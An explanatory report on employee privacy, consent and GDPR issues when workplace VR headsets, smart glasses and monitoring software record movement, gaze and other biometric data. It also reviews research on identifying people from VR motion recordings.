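# Employee privacy and consent when workplace AI, headsets and smart glasses collect biometric and behavioural data

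## What are these tools, and what do "biometric" and "behavioural" data mean?

This report covers headsets and smart glasses that workers wear, and software that logs and scores what they do. These tools turn a person's movements, gaze, speech and typing into records that an employer can store, compare and pass on. Privacy law limits what the employer may do with those records, and much of the dispute is about whether a worker's consent is valid when the employer is the one asking for it.

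A technician at a power company might spend a morning learning to shut down a high-voltage cabinet. She wears a virtual reality (VR) headset, which replaces her view of the room with a simulated substation, and holds two controllers that stand in for her hands. The headset reports the position of her head and hands many times a second. The training app marks each step right or wrong, and her supervisor gets a score. In the afternoon she writes up her notes on a company laptop, where another program counts her keystrokes, logs which windows she has open and turns the totals into an activity score for the same supervisor. All of this equipment is ordinary, and it collects data about her even though she types in almost nothing about herself.

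Her headset is a form of extended reality (XR), which covers VR and augmented reality (AR). AR adds digital content to what the wearer sees. Smart glasses have a camera, microphones and often a display or an AI assistant. Employers buy XR largely to rehearse work that is dangerous, expensive or hard to stage. Williams (2026), in *Axon Commits US $35 Million to Varjo's First Wireless Headset*, reports that police officers use VR courses from Axon, a public safety company, to practise calming a distressed person. In Ukraine, the headset maker Varjo and a partner announced 39 training systems so that crews could learn vehicle procedures while the vehicles were needed elsewhere. Smart glasses suit people whose hands are full. Basu (2025), in *AI Smart Glasses Promise Workplace Wonders, Risks*, describes them guiding warehouse workers to products, helping to assemble cars and assisting surgeons.

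Employers can use VR training to assess workers as well as teach them. Walmart has promoted employees partly on their performance at VR tasks since 2019, according to Carter and Egliston in *All work and no play in the future of virtual reality*. The headset maker PICO advertises eye movement analysis to business customers as "objective, precise". Carter and Egliston, who study digital media, deny that such data is objective, because somebody chose what to collect and why. Their examples of harm come from an Australian welfare-debt scheme and police facial recognition, so their warning about VR relies on analogy.

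Monitoring software, which critics often call "bossware", runs on the computers and phones people already use for work. Employers want it to provide evidence of hours and output, and early signs of data theft. Simple versions count events, while AI versions also summarise the counts, compare workers and flag what looks unusual. Carter and Egliston feared that the productivity tracking in Amazon's warehouses and in Microsoft 365 would spread to VR, and the software connections that would allow this are on sale. In *Changes to Meta Horizon Managed Services*, a customer notice from the device-management firm ArborXR, Nathan Sales offers "data integrations that connect XR to your existing systems and reporting". Such a link could put the technician's two scores in one file, although Sales names no employer that has done this.

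### Provided, observed and inferred data

ITIF's *Balancing User Privacy and Innovation in Augmented and Virtual Reality*, a report from a Washington think tank, distinguishes information users provide, information they generate by using a device, and information others infer about them. The technician's name and height are provided data, because she entered them. The path of her hands and the timing of her keystrokes are observed data, because sensors and logs recorded them while she was doing something else. Most behavioural data, meaning records of what a person does, is observed data. Inferred data is whatever a program or an analyst computes from the rest, such as a guess that she is tired.

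ITIF also has a finer, four-class scheme in which "observed" data includes both what people enter about themselves and what sensors pick up. For employees, it is better to keep these apart, because workers notice when they fill in a form but seldom notice a sensor. In ITIF's example of the step from observation to inference, heart rate is observed and the calories burned are computed from it.

Inferred data can be wrong even when the measurements behind it are right. Suppose a technician waits four seconds before opening a breaker. The program may infer that she is unsure of the procedure when she is actually being careful. She could correct a misspelt name in her file at once, but she may never learn that the file contains a judgement about her confidence, or how the program reached it.

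Employers can also use ITIF's argument that data collection is "critical to the core functions" of a headset, which has to track the wearer's head and hands to draw the scene. A worker therefore can't refuse the tracking and still do the training. ITIF concludes that lawmakers should target actual harms and avoid rules that treat all XR data alike. The headset does need this data to draw the scene, but it needs each hand position for only a fraction of a second, so an employer that still has the positions at a worker's annual appraisal has them because someone chose to keep them.

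### Why "biometric" means more to an engineer than to a lawyer

To an engineer, biometric data is any measurement of the body or its behaviour, such as pulse, pupil size, gait or typing rhythm. Carter and Egliston use a narrower definition from computer security: personal data that comes from someone's unique characteristics and can confirm who they are. They call the use of a VR headset "likely biometric" on that basis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines the term more narrowly still, as data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification.

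The technician's telemetry is the stream of positions and rotations from her headset and controllers. One row might record that at 10:14:03 her right hand was 1.12 metres above the floor, 0.41 metres in front of her head and tilted by 30 degrees. The next row, recorded a few hundredths of a second later, has slightly different numbers. An hour of training yields many thousands of rows, none of which contains a name. To the engineer, the file is biometric from the first row because it measures a body in motion, even though it does not yet identify anyone.

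A headset recording can be linked to a named worker in several ways, the simplest being a login. Meta's software for business headsets has had an Individual Mode, which sets up a headset for one person with their own Meta account, and a Shared Mode, which has a reduced menu of apps chosen by an administrator, as UploadVR's *Meta Is Shutting Down Its Quest For Business Program* (2026) explains. Sharing a headset does not guarantee anonymity. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to stop selling Quest headsets to businesses, discontinue multiple VR features* (2026) describes employees logging in to a shared headset, which then applies the access rules in their own profiles. A booking sheet could also identify the worker if it shows who had the headset when the recording was made. Even without a login or booking sheet, an analyst could compare the recording with earlier ones of known workers and look for the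 closest match in reach and manner of moving.

Any of these routes makes the trace personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the GDPR applies to it. Only the comparison with earlier recordings uses the technician's body to establish who she is, which makes it the clear case of biometric data in the EU's legal sense. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as biometric if it could identify someone but nobody has yet used it that way. An employer might thus say truthfully that it processes no biometric data in the legal sense while it stores every hand movement of a named employee, who would learn very little from that statement.

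### The parties, and four legal terms

The technician's day involves several parties. She is the employee, the person the data is about. Her employer chose the headset, ordered the training and reads both scores. The device maker built the headset and may also run the accounts it uses. An app developer wrote the simulated substation, and a monitoring vendor supplies the program on the laptop. Companies with many headsets often hire a device-management firm such as ArborXR.

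The GDPR assigns duties to these organisations according to the decisions they make. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is the controller for the technician's two scores because it wanted them and arranged for them. The monitoring vendor is a processor as long as it follows the employer's instructions. If the vendor also uses her logs for its own purposes, such as developing a new product, it is a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

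Employees often have to go through their employer to get their own records. When Meta was about to close Horizon Workrooms, its virtual meeting room, it told users how to download their information. According to Meta, users whose organisation managed their account could do so only if the administrator allowed downloads.

Every use of personal data under the GDPR also needs a legal basis. The six possible bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, an employer must have a real interest, need to use the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the person's rights. An employer may rely on different bases for different uses of the same data. For example, a legal duty to train staff might justify using the data for safety training, but the activity score on the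 laptop would need another basis.

Consent is the best known of the six and the least reliable at work. It means specific, informed and freely given agreement, and an employee who expects trouble for refusing may not be free to give it. People tend to mistake tapping "Accept" for this kind of consent. The technician may have to tap it before the headset starts, but that doesn't show that her employer relies on consent, or that her consent would be valid if it did.

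### Workplace XR at the end of 2026

Meta shipped 89.6% of mixed reality headsets, which blend digital objects with a view of the real room, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* by the market researcher IDC. Its partial retreat from the business market therefore matters. Meta closed Workrooms on 16 February 2026 and said it would delete the associated data. On 20 February it stopped selling the business versions of its Quest headsets and paid subscriptions to Horizon managed services, the software administrators use to manage a company's headsets. It made that software free from the same day and promised to support existing customers until 4 January 2030 (Meta, 2026).

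An employer can still start a VR programme on consumer Quests, using Meta's management software, which is now in maintenance mode. UploadVR reported that Meta would take no new customers for the software, but Meta's own notice offers free licences from 20 February, and Sales explains that companies can buy Quests from ordinary shops and enrol them. ArborXR has a commercial interest in managing such headsets, but its account here fits Meta's. Meta is also continuing with VR, and Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, reports a much lighter device due in 2027.

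Microsoft discontinued HoloLens 2, an AR headset for businesses, and will end all support from 2028, according to 9to5Mac's *Microsoft quits the XR headset market by discontinuing HoloLens 2*. Magic Leap no longer sells the Magic Leap 2 and will support existing units through 31 December 2027. Lenovo is moving from what it called a business-first XR strategy to consumer products under its Motorola brand, according to its statement in UC Today's *Lenovo Shuts Down XR Unit as Company Pivots to AI Wearables*. An employer that still uses a HoloLens 2 in 2028 will be collecting data about its staff on a device that no longer gets security fixes.

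Plenty of headsets remain on sale to employers:

- PICO, which belongs to TikTok's parent ByteDance, markets the PICO 4 Ultra Enterprise with tools for managing many headsets at once. On 2 December 2026 it launched the Space Pro in China, with an enterprise version at about $3,750, and plans to bring the Space Pro to other countries in 2027, as Hayden (2026), in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, reports.
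- Samsung (2026) added business management to its Galaxy XR in April, including remote locking and wiping, and promised updates for up to five years from the headset's launch in October 2025.
- Varjo made 83% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 in defence and aerospace. Williams reports that Axon has ordered $35 million worth of its first wireless headset, with deliveries due to start in the first half of 2028.
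- Apple's Vision Pro still starts at $3,700 in the United States, by Hayden's comparison, but its future looks poor. MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees* (2026) relays reports that Apple has cancelled two successors and turned to smart glasses.

The number of employers using these tools is harder to establish. In *Apple, Meta, and Microsoft Are All Out of Enterprise XR Hardware*, Whitfield (2026) argued in May that demand "has never been stronger" and that specialist suppliers would take over from the big technology companies. He cited unnamed surveys in which, he said, 75% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one VR programme, and a Forrester estimate of a 219% return on VR training, from a study that Meta paid for. Two of the suppliers he listed, Lenovo and Magic Leap, no longer fit his argument. IDC's figures for the second quarter show shipments of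 mixed reality headsets down 22.3% from a year earlier and VR headsets down 37.6%. Those figures combine consumers and companies, so they don't establish how many employers use headsets either.

IDC found that shipments of its main category of display glasses rose 79.8% over the same year. Shipments of glasses without a display, the type Meta sells under the Ray-Ban name, reached about 2.25 million units in the first quarter of 2026, up 167%, and IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) forecasts 13.6 million for the full year. Most of the buyers are presumably consumers, but companies such as Vuzix and RealWear have made industrial models for years. RealWear's Navigator Z1 has a safety rating for explosive environments, and Whitfield describes Vuzix kits that let field technicians show a remote expert what is in front of them.

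Amazon has the largest workplace rollout with published targets. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026), citing a column by Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion, reports that the company wants 5,000 delivery drivers wearing camera glasses by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 by the end of 2027. The glasses direct drivers to the right package and door, and take still pictures every few seconds for an AI system that maps neighbourhoods. Amazon says that it uses the data only to improve delivery and that wearing the glasses is voluntary for drivers and for its delivery partners. Lee is sceptical, pointing to the heavy pressure on drivers to finish their routes. If the glasses save time at every stop, that pressure may lead drivers to wear them even though they are officially optional.

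## What do headsets and smart glasses record about a worker?

Amazon's delivery glasses take a photograph every few seconds, and a driver can easily imagine what each one shows. Most of what a VR headset records is harder to imagine because it consists of numbers that nobody looks at one by one. Each sensor collects data for a purpose, such as working out where the wearer's head is, and the privacy problems start with the data that remains after it has served that purpose.

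### Movement

Most consumer systems track the headset and two hand controllers to draw the scene. According to *Assessing the Feasibility of an Open-Source Virtual Reality Mirror Visual Feedback Module*, a pilot study of VR for people with a chronic pain condition, each device gives its position along three axes and its rotation about three axes in every frame. That makes 18 numbers per frame for the three devices.

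Jeremy Bailenson, a Stanford researcher whose article UploadVR summarised, put the sampling rate at up to 90 times a second. With 18 numbers per sample, a 20-minute session at that rate would produce 1,944,000 numbers (18 × 90 × 1,200 seconds), filling 108,000 rows in the technician's file. The pain study saved only every third frame, about 30 a second, which would still yield 648,000 numbers. Both totals overstate how much of the data is new, since a head hardly moves in a ninetieth of a second, but the data still show in detail how someone reaches, turns and hesitates.

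The training app needs to keep very little of this. It has to record that the technician opened the breaker before she touched the cable, but it can store that as a single timestamped event, without the path her hand took.

Some headsets can also track bare hands with their cameras. According to Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the headset estimates the location of points such as the knuckles, and deletes both the images and the points in real time. Meta keeps figures on how well the tracking worked. However, its US privacy policy for headsets and glasses lists the headset's position and the controllers' speed among the data it collects (Meta, 2025; Meta publishes other versions for other regions).

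Apps also get the movement data, usually without asking permission. *When VR Meets BCI* (2026) reports that the mainstream developer tools, including the OpenXR standard, do not restrict an app's access to a headset's motion sensors. Those sensors can detect tiny vibrations of the face, from which researchers have tried to infer heartbeat and breathing.

### Rooms, eyes and faces

A standalone headset uses outward-facing cameras to work out where it is. Meta says that the Quest processes raw images of the surroundings on the device. The headset can still share the size of the room's walls, surfaces and objects, and their distance from the headset. This information is unlikely to be sensitive in a company training room, but for a technician who trains at home, it describes the layout of her living room. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of this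 in HR Brew's *As workers enter the metaverse, how much privacy will they surrender*. Crashes are an exception to the on-device processing of images, because a Quest that crashes sends Meta a log with the user's ID and very small fragments of whatever the cameras or microphones were picking up.

Inward-facing cameras track the wearer's eyes. This lets the headset draw the spot the wearer is looking at sharply and use less computing power on the rest, and it lets the wearer select things by looking at them. On Meta's Quest Pro, software on the headset uses infrared images of the eyes to estimate gaze direction, then deletes the images. Meta calls the estimate "abstracted gaze data". Under Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), either the headset or Meta's servers may process this estimate. An older Meta notice for shared business headsets (2023) adds that crash logs may contain recent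 gaze data and that Meta deletes those logs within 90 days.

Deleting the images of a technician's eyes protects her iris data, because nobody can later extract an image of her iris from a list of gaze directions. But it does little for a worker who is worried about her supervisor, because gaze directions matched to the scene would show that she never looked at the warning label, or that she spent half a minute looking at the clock.

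Face tracking on the Quest Pro works the same way but tracks expressions instead of gaze. Apps can receive the expression data if the wearer allows it, and Meta says it does not control what they then do with it. An employer can avoid collecting both kinds of data by choosing a headset without these sensors. Meta (2025) says in a security paper for schools that only the Quest Pro, of the four headsets its management software covers, has eye and face sensors, and that they are off by default.

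Sharing a headset undermines that default. According to the 2023 notice, if one person turns on eye tracking in a shared session, the headset may also process eye data from the next person who wears it, unless that person turns the feature off. Meta allows the first user to permit this only as the other person's "legally authorized representative", which hardly any colleague would be.

Headset makers differ on whether raw eye images can leave the device. Like Meta, PICO says in its data sheet for the PICO 4 Enterprise that the headset discards raw images of hands, eyes, face and room immediately after processing. Magic Leap, however, has a transparency policy for apps that send eye data off the Magic Leap 2, "whether in raw or processed form". Its examples include streaming eye images to an external display and sending pupil sizes to a server. An employer therefore can't rely on Meta's notice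 to conclude that eye images stay on every headset.

### Voice, pulse and muscle signals

Microphones pick up commands, calls and the sound used to animate an avatar's lips. When someone uses Meta's voice services on a headset, the company processes the recording, a transcript and any background sound, which can include a colleague talking at the next desk. It does this even when the wearer activates the assistant by mistake. Depending on the settings, people as well as machines may review stored conversations to improve speech recognition. Answering a command takes a few seconds of audio, and Meta uses whatever it keeps after that to improve its products.

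*Usable Privacy in Virtual Worlds* (2025) reports that some headsets can supply data on heart rate and even electrical brain activity. Certain smart glasses measure pulse and breathing, and a few models estimate stress or mood, according to *Smart glasses* (June 2026), a compendium of the G7 data protection authorities' positions compiled by CNIL, the French authority. No device needs a worker's pulse to draw a scene or show a parts list, so an employer that collects it has chosen to measure the worker's body and can't argue that the equipment wouldn't work otherwise. Pupil size is less clear, because a camera that finds the pupil to track gaze can usually measure it as well.

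Meta's wristband, the newest sensor, controls the company's glasses by reading the electrical signals muscles produce during gestures such as pinching finger and thumb or tracing handwriting without a pen. According to Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), the band combines these signals with motion readings and converts them into a command. The signals are not needed after the command is carried out, but if the wearer reports a fault, Meta receives the sensor data, links it to the wearer's account, and keeps it until the wearer deletes the data or the account. Meta may also use the data to develop products.

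In a white paper, Meta (2025) says the band reads muscle activity and senses no signals from the brain. The distinction is technically sound, but it may not settle the data's legal status in California, where the definition of neural data includes data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

### From the sensor to the employer's dashboard

*SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data in XR and found that people can get this data without hacking a device or system. The company that controls the headset's operating system receives the cleanest readings, before any privacy software can blur them, though it is also easy to identify and hold responsible. App developers receive the data through the official programming interface. Other people in a shared virtual room can record an avatar and reconstruct the movements of the person behind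 it, who may never find out. Others may obtain recordings later. The review is about attackers, and most employers are not attackers, but employers and their suppliers obtain the data by the same ordinary routes.

Suppose the technician's company runs Quest headsets with Meta's management software and creates an account for her. Before she can use it, she must acknowledge three privacy documents and agree to three sets of rules, according to Meta's question-and-answer sheet for business customers. In its notice for managed headsets, Meta (2025) says it handles her account details on her employer's instructions, as a processor would. But when she uses the headset, Meta also collects data under its own general policies, and for that data it looks more like a controller. Meta promises not to use the data from such accounts to personalise advertising.

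The administrator at a worker's company can see her name, employee number, department and job title, as well as when she logged in and out, from which device, and whether she failed a two-factor check. Meta may also tell the company roughly where the headset is, which apps she installed and how she uses them. Neither list includes her movements or gaze, but Meta introduces the second with "such as", so it may not be complete.

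An administrator can also ask to see what a wearer sees. The request appears inside the headset, and if the wearer accepts, her view appears on the administrator's screen. Meta expected one administrator to be able to start as many as 48 of these views at once. A trainer has good reason to want this, since he otherwise can't see what is happening to a trainee who is stuck in a virtual substation. But the trainee is less free to decline when the person asking also signs off the course.

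Her training score reaches the supervisor by a different route. Meta says it does not receive the data that third-party apps process, and that the developer's terms apply to that data. The technician could read all six of Meta's documents and still not know how the training vendor scores her or how long it keeps her movement data. The vendor's privacy policy may not tell her much either. *Usable Privacy in Virtual Worlds* cites a study of VR apps' network traffic by Trimananda and colleagues, which found that privacy policies did not adequately disclose about 70% of the transmissions. The study covered VR apps in general, so the share for workplace training apps could be higher or lower.

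Meta's business terms require the employer, as the customer, to give users accurate and complete disclosures about the data it handles and to obtain any consent the law requires. This is reasonable, since the employer is the only party that deals with all the others in the chain. But an employer that has never asked its training vendor what data the vendor stores has agreed to give staff information it doesn't have.

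Under its *Data Use Statement* (2025), which applies to users in the EU, Varjo collects details of the computer and headset, the applications launched, the length of each session and error messages. The statement does not list movement or gaze recordings. Collection can be continuous, and Varjo keeps each type of data for as long as it considers it useful, which barely limits retention. Users can control collection through their account settings, and business customers with secure packages may have it disabled entirely. Users can also request data covered by the EU's Data Act, a law on access to data from connected products.

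PICO says that all its enterprise headsets can run offline without an account. For a power company that uses them to rehearse shutting down its equipment, offline use is probably more valuable than any privacy notice, because the company doesn't have to rely on the maker's promises about data the maker never receives. But this protects technicians only from the maker, since their employer can still copy the training app's records from the headset.

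### How a training session becomes a score

The best-known case of a headset helping to judge staff is at Walmart, which has used VR results in promotion decisions. HR Brew lists the company as a client of Strivr, a VR training vendor. A basic score needs very little data. For example, an app can score a technician on whether she opened the right breaker, in the right order and within the time allowed. A more ambitious app could also check whether she looked at the voltage indicator first, or whether her hand wavered on the way to the switch. These extra measures would make the score look more scientific, and she would find them much harder to dispute.

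Head and hand movements in VR are easy to record, but the recording means little on its own. *VRrec* (Kobylinski, Muczynski and colleagues, 2026) presents a free research tool that runs in the background on a PC while someone uses any other VR application, and writes the position and rotation of their head and hands to a text file. It needs no programming and no help from the application's maker. Kobylinski and colleagues built it for psychologists, but nothing in the design would stop an employer with PC-based headsets from running it.

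The program does not record what happens in the virtual world. It records that a hand moved forward 40 centimetres, but not whether the hand was reaching for a switch or waving, so an observer has to mark events by pressing a key. Kobylinski and colleagues acknowledge that movement data alone has no context and does not measure any psychological trait. The training vendor does have the context, because its app has data on where the switch was and when the alarm went off. The vendor is therefore far better placed than the headset maker to judge workers from their movements.

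Researchers have used movement to study people at work. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which the *VRrec* paper describes, participants sorted objects next to a computer-generated co-worker whose productivity the researchers controlled. The co-worker's pace had no overall effect on output. However, competitive participants performed significantly better beside a productive partner, and their head and hand movements indicated that they took greater care. An employer might want to know which of its staff respond to pressure in this way, but the staff might not want their employer to learn this from a sorting task.

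Mir told HR Brew in 2022 that employers could use records of where workers look, and for how long, as grounds for discipline, because an employer with enough data can generally find a reason in it. Kavya Pearlman of the Extended Reality Safety Initiative, a nonprofit, expected that hiring managers might search VR data for signs of a candidate's mental effort. Neither named an employer that had done so, and their warnings are now several years old. Employers have a much stronger case for logging which steps a trainee got right than for keeping records of her gaze and hand path. The log can protect her from a supervisor who dislikes her, provided that she can see it.

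### Glasses that help, and cameras that collect

Smart glasses can guide warehouse staff to products and put instructions and warnings in a maintenance worker's field of view, according to the G7 compendium. Surgeons can use them to stream an operation from their viewpoint to a distant expert or to students.

These jobs need very different amounts of recording. Showing a repair manual doesn't require a camera. Reading a shelf label takes one image, held for a moment, and a remote expert needs live video but not a copy of it. A stored picture is necessary only when the job calls for a record, such as proof that a parcel arrived or how a machine looked before the repair. An employer that keeps all the footage from every pair of glasses is storing images that the first three jobs don't need.

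Workers also bring their own glasses. With Meta's, a photograph goes to the glasses and the wearer's phone, and Meta processes it only if the wearer turns on cloud processing, uploads the picture to a Meta service such as Instagram, or involves Meta's AI assistant. So a mechanic who photographs a pump keeps the picture on her phone. If she asks the assistant what is wrong with the pump, the picture goes to Meta along with whoever is standing behind the pump, and Meta may use it to improve its products. Meta also stores the audio and transcript of her question by default, although she can delete them in the app.

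Robot developers want video of ordinary physical work filmed from the worker's viewpoint, and some companies have had workers wear head-mounted cameras to produce it. The recording is the product, so there is no surplus footage to delete. The training set includes the worker's hands, technique and surroundings, as well as colleagues who walk past. The purpose of these recordings is clear, but the G7 compendium covers a less clear case, in which a company collects recordings for one purpose and later wants to use them to train AI. European authorities have pointed out that the company then needs proper legal grounds for the new use, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds that it must inform the users.

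### People who wear nothing

A worker can take off her own headset, but a colleague facing someone in smart glasses has no equipment to remove, no settings to change and no account through which to request the footage. European authorities noted years ago that glasses lack the usual signs of recording, such as a raised phone. Makers have responded by adding a small light that comes on when the camera does. According to the compendium, some authorities doubt that the light works, because no comprehensive field tests have shown that it gives the public enough notice. The Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection in technology, has suggested that very small devices broadcast a signal instead, which would help only bystanders carrying a device that can receive it.

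According to the compendium, getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. People who don't know they have been recorded also won't ask to see the recording or have it erased. Makers rarely give wearers the raw sensor data behind what the app displays, so wearers usually can't check whether the app is accurate. The Berlin Group recommends that wearing such devices at work be voluntary, that employees who decline suffer no disadvantage, and that employees be able to challenge the data.

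Smart glasses should be treated differently from the security cameras that offices, shops and warehouses have had for decades, because they move with their wearer and, combined with face recognition and location data, can track someone from room to room. The compendium reports that Japanese courts have tended to dismiss complaints about fixed cameras not installed to follow a particular person. It creates no new rules, and much of it restates opinions from 2014, 2015 and 2019, when few people had seen smart glasses outside a demonstration.

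In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers at Sama, a company in Kenya that labelled images for Meta's AI. The workers described footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses of people undressing and using the bathroom. They also reported seeing credit card numbers and financial documents, and in one case, glasses left on a bedside table had filmed a partner without consent (Fortune, 2026). Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the reports, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

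The reports led two buyers of the glasses to sue Meta and Luxottica of America on 4 March 2026. The case, Bartone v. Meta, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the buyers objected that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" gave a false sense of control, because Meta had not made the cloud processing and human review clear enough. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, lists 19 named plaintiffs.

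A further amended complaint of 31 August matters more for workplaces because it adds people who never bought or wore the glasses. Its central argument, Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’*, is that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording or to let Meta add it to a mass of other data. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta's face blurring doesn't work and that workers who raised concerns lost their jobs, according to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026).

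Meta disputes the allegations, and the plaintiffs have not proved them in court. Both sides agree that Meta may review content people share with its AI assistant, sometimes through contractors. Meta says it first filters the data to protect privacy. They disagree about whether Meta told people clearly enough and whether the filter works. Employers can already conclude that if someone asks the assistant a question in a staff room, a stranger may later see images of the staff.

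In *Smart glasses at work*, Noga Rosenthal, chief privacy officer of Ampersand, proposes a workplace policy that would forbid recording in toilets, locker rooms, lactation rooms and confidential meetings. Everywhere else, employees would have to ask for consent, whatever the local law requires. Some US states require written consent before anyone captures a voiceprint or the geometry of a face. A company could include a release in its onboarding papers, but visitors and customers don't sign those, and Rosenthal concedes that collecting signatures in a corridor or cafeteria is unrealistic.

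A complete ban would be simpler, and Rosenthal accepts one for places such as schools and hospitals. Elsewhere she thinks a ban could fail, because managers can't reliably tell recording glasses from ordinary ones and might order someone to take off a plain prescription pair. Some employees also need smart glasses because of a disability, for example to read live captions of conversations around them. For them she suggests case-by-case permission, with safeguards such as storage on the company's own network and automatic deletion. Colleagues whose words appear in the captions would still rely on those safeguards.

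## What can movement and gaze data reveal, and can it be made anonymous?

Deleting employees' names from training recordings makes the recordings anonymous only if nobody can tell from the movements who made each one. Researchers have tested how well programs can identify people this way, mostly using recordings of people playing games, and some have tried to infer age, health or state of mind from the same data. Others have built defences, but several of these failed against later attacks.

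### How a program recognises someone from their movements

The largest test, *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used data from Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music with a sword in each hand. Keen players install an extension that uploads their scores to a public leaderboard, with a recording of the movements behind each score so that others can check for cheating. The leaderboard's administrators gave the researchers 2,669,886 of these recordings, from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries.

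The program first splits each recording into short windows. Nair and colleagues used the second before a player cut a block and the second after it. The head and the two hands each have three position values and four orientation values, 21 in all. For each value, the program computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation over each second, which gives 105 numbers per second, or 210 for the two seconds. Another 22 numbers describe the block and the cut, such as where the block was and how accurately the player hit it, for a total of 232.

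To train the system, the researchers took 150 two-second windows of each player's data, five minutes in total, and labelled them with that player's identity. They used software that builds decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests such as whether the headset rose above 1.71 metres. A single model that chose among all 55,541 players would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so they trained ten models on about 5,500 players each, ten more on a reshuffled division of the same players, and five extra ones for players whom the first 20 models tended to confuse.

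To match a new session to a player, the program computes the same 232 numbers for each window and combines the probabilities that the models assign to each player. The researchers tested it only on sessions that it had not trained on, almost all of which took place on a different day. The program named the right player 94.33% of the time with 100 seconds of motion, 73.20% with 10 seconds and 48.45% with two seconds. A random guess would be right 0.0018% of the time. Even with 100 seconds, the program wrongly identified about 3,150 players, so a match alone would be poor grounds for disciplining anyone.

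Some of the information the models used came from body size. The two most useful numbers were the headset's greatest height before and after the cut, and the next six mostly reflected arm length. But measurements of this kind contributed only 22.9% of the information, while patterns of movement contributed 73.9%.

### How much information singles out an employee

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 15.8 bits for one of 55,541 players and about 9 for one of 500 employees. Nair and colleagues estimate that their eight best features, which track height and reach, together supply about 12 bits. In principle, 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 people, which is more than enough to single out one employee in a company of 500.

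The 12 bits would not separate all 500 employees. Even if all 4,096 possible values were equally likely, about 57 employees would share a value with a colleague. The real number would be higher because people's heights cluster around the average. Movement patterns could then tell many of these employees apart. The employer also rarely starts with 500 candidates. If the file shows the date of the session and 12 people took the course that day, identifying one of them takes only 3.6 bits. A supervisor who knows that one of the 12 is very tall may be able to pick out that person's data without a program.

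Removing names from a training log therefore does not by itself make it anonymous. To identify most of the staff, someone would still need labelled recordings to compare with the log, and the employer and its training vendor are the most likely to have them. The GDPR's definition determines whether the law also treats the log as biometric data.

Smaller studies are closer in size to a workforce. In *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (2020), Miller, Herrera and colleagues recorded 511 people watching videos in a headset, and their program identified the right person 95% of the time from five minutes of data. The task was easier than it sounds because, as Nair and colleagues point out, each person's ten short sessions all took place on the same day and people watching a video hardly move, so the program may have identified them mostly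 by height.

In *Personal identifiability and obfuscation of user tracking data from VR training sessions*, Moore and colleagues (2021) studied an actual VR training application. They identified 60 users with 91% accuracy, but accuracy dropped notably when they matched people across separate sessions. The lowest accuracy comes from Pfeuffer and colleagues (2019), who asked 22 people to point, grab, walk and type on two occasions and identified them at most 40% of the time.

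*A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) followed 232 people through eight weekly sessions of about half an hour each. A longer gap between the training recordings and the test made people harder to identify from their movements, but recording more sessions of each person made them much easier to identify. An employer that runs VR courses every week therefore becomes better able to identify its staff than one that runs a single long course, even if it never intends to do so.

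| Study | Activity | People | Bits needed | Right by chance | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeuffer and colleagues (2019) | Pointing, grabbing, walking, typing | 22 | 4.5 | 4.5% | up to 40% |
| Moore and colleagues (2021) | VR training application | 60 | 5.9 | 1.7% | 91% |
| Miller and colleagues (2023) | Virtual classroom | 232 | 7.9 | 0.4% | 70% |
| Miller and colleagues (2020) | Watching 360-degree videos | 511 | 9.0 | 0.2% | 95% |
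| Nair and colleagues (2023) | Beat Saber | 55,541 | 15.8 | 0.002% | 94% |

The activity, the amount of data and the gap between sessions affect accuracy at least as much as the number of candidates does, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily down the table.

### From a game to a training room

The Beat Saber result may not hold for a workplace app. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features are arguably unique to the game and that whether the result generalises remains to be shown. Their program was right over 99.5% of the time for players who had uploaded 100 or more recordings, but much less often for players with five or fewer, even though they trained it on the same amount of data for each player. Practice seems to give people a consistent style, which a technician who rehearses shutting down a cabinet twice a year has had little chance to develop.

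Some of the success in recognising players may also have come from recognising their equipment, since they owned more than 20 types of headset. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023), a separate study of Beat Saber players, used movement data to identify which of two groups of controllers a player was holding, and was right 85% of the time. Hardware differences would not help identify people in a company where everyone uses the same model.

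Other features of a training course would make identification easier. Every trainee performs the same steps, such as opening the breaker, in the same order, so the program can compare people making the same movements. The vendor also knows where the breaker was, and the program has to distinguish among only dozens or hundreds of people. Finding out how identifiable the technician's recordings are would require testing recordings from her course, ideally made months apart.

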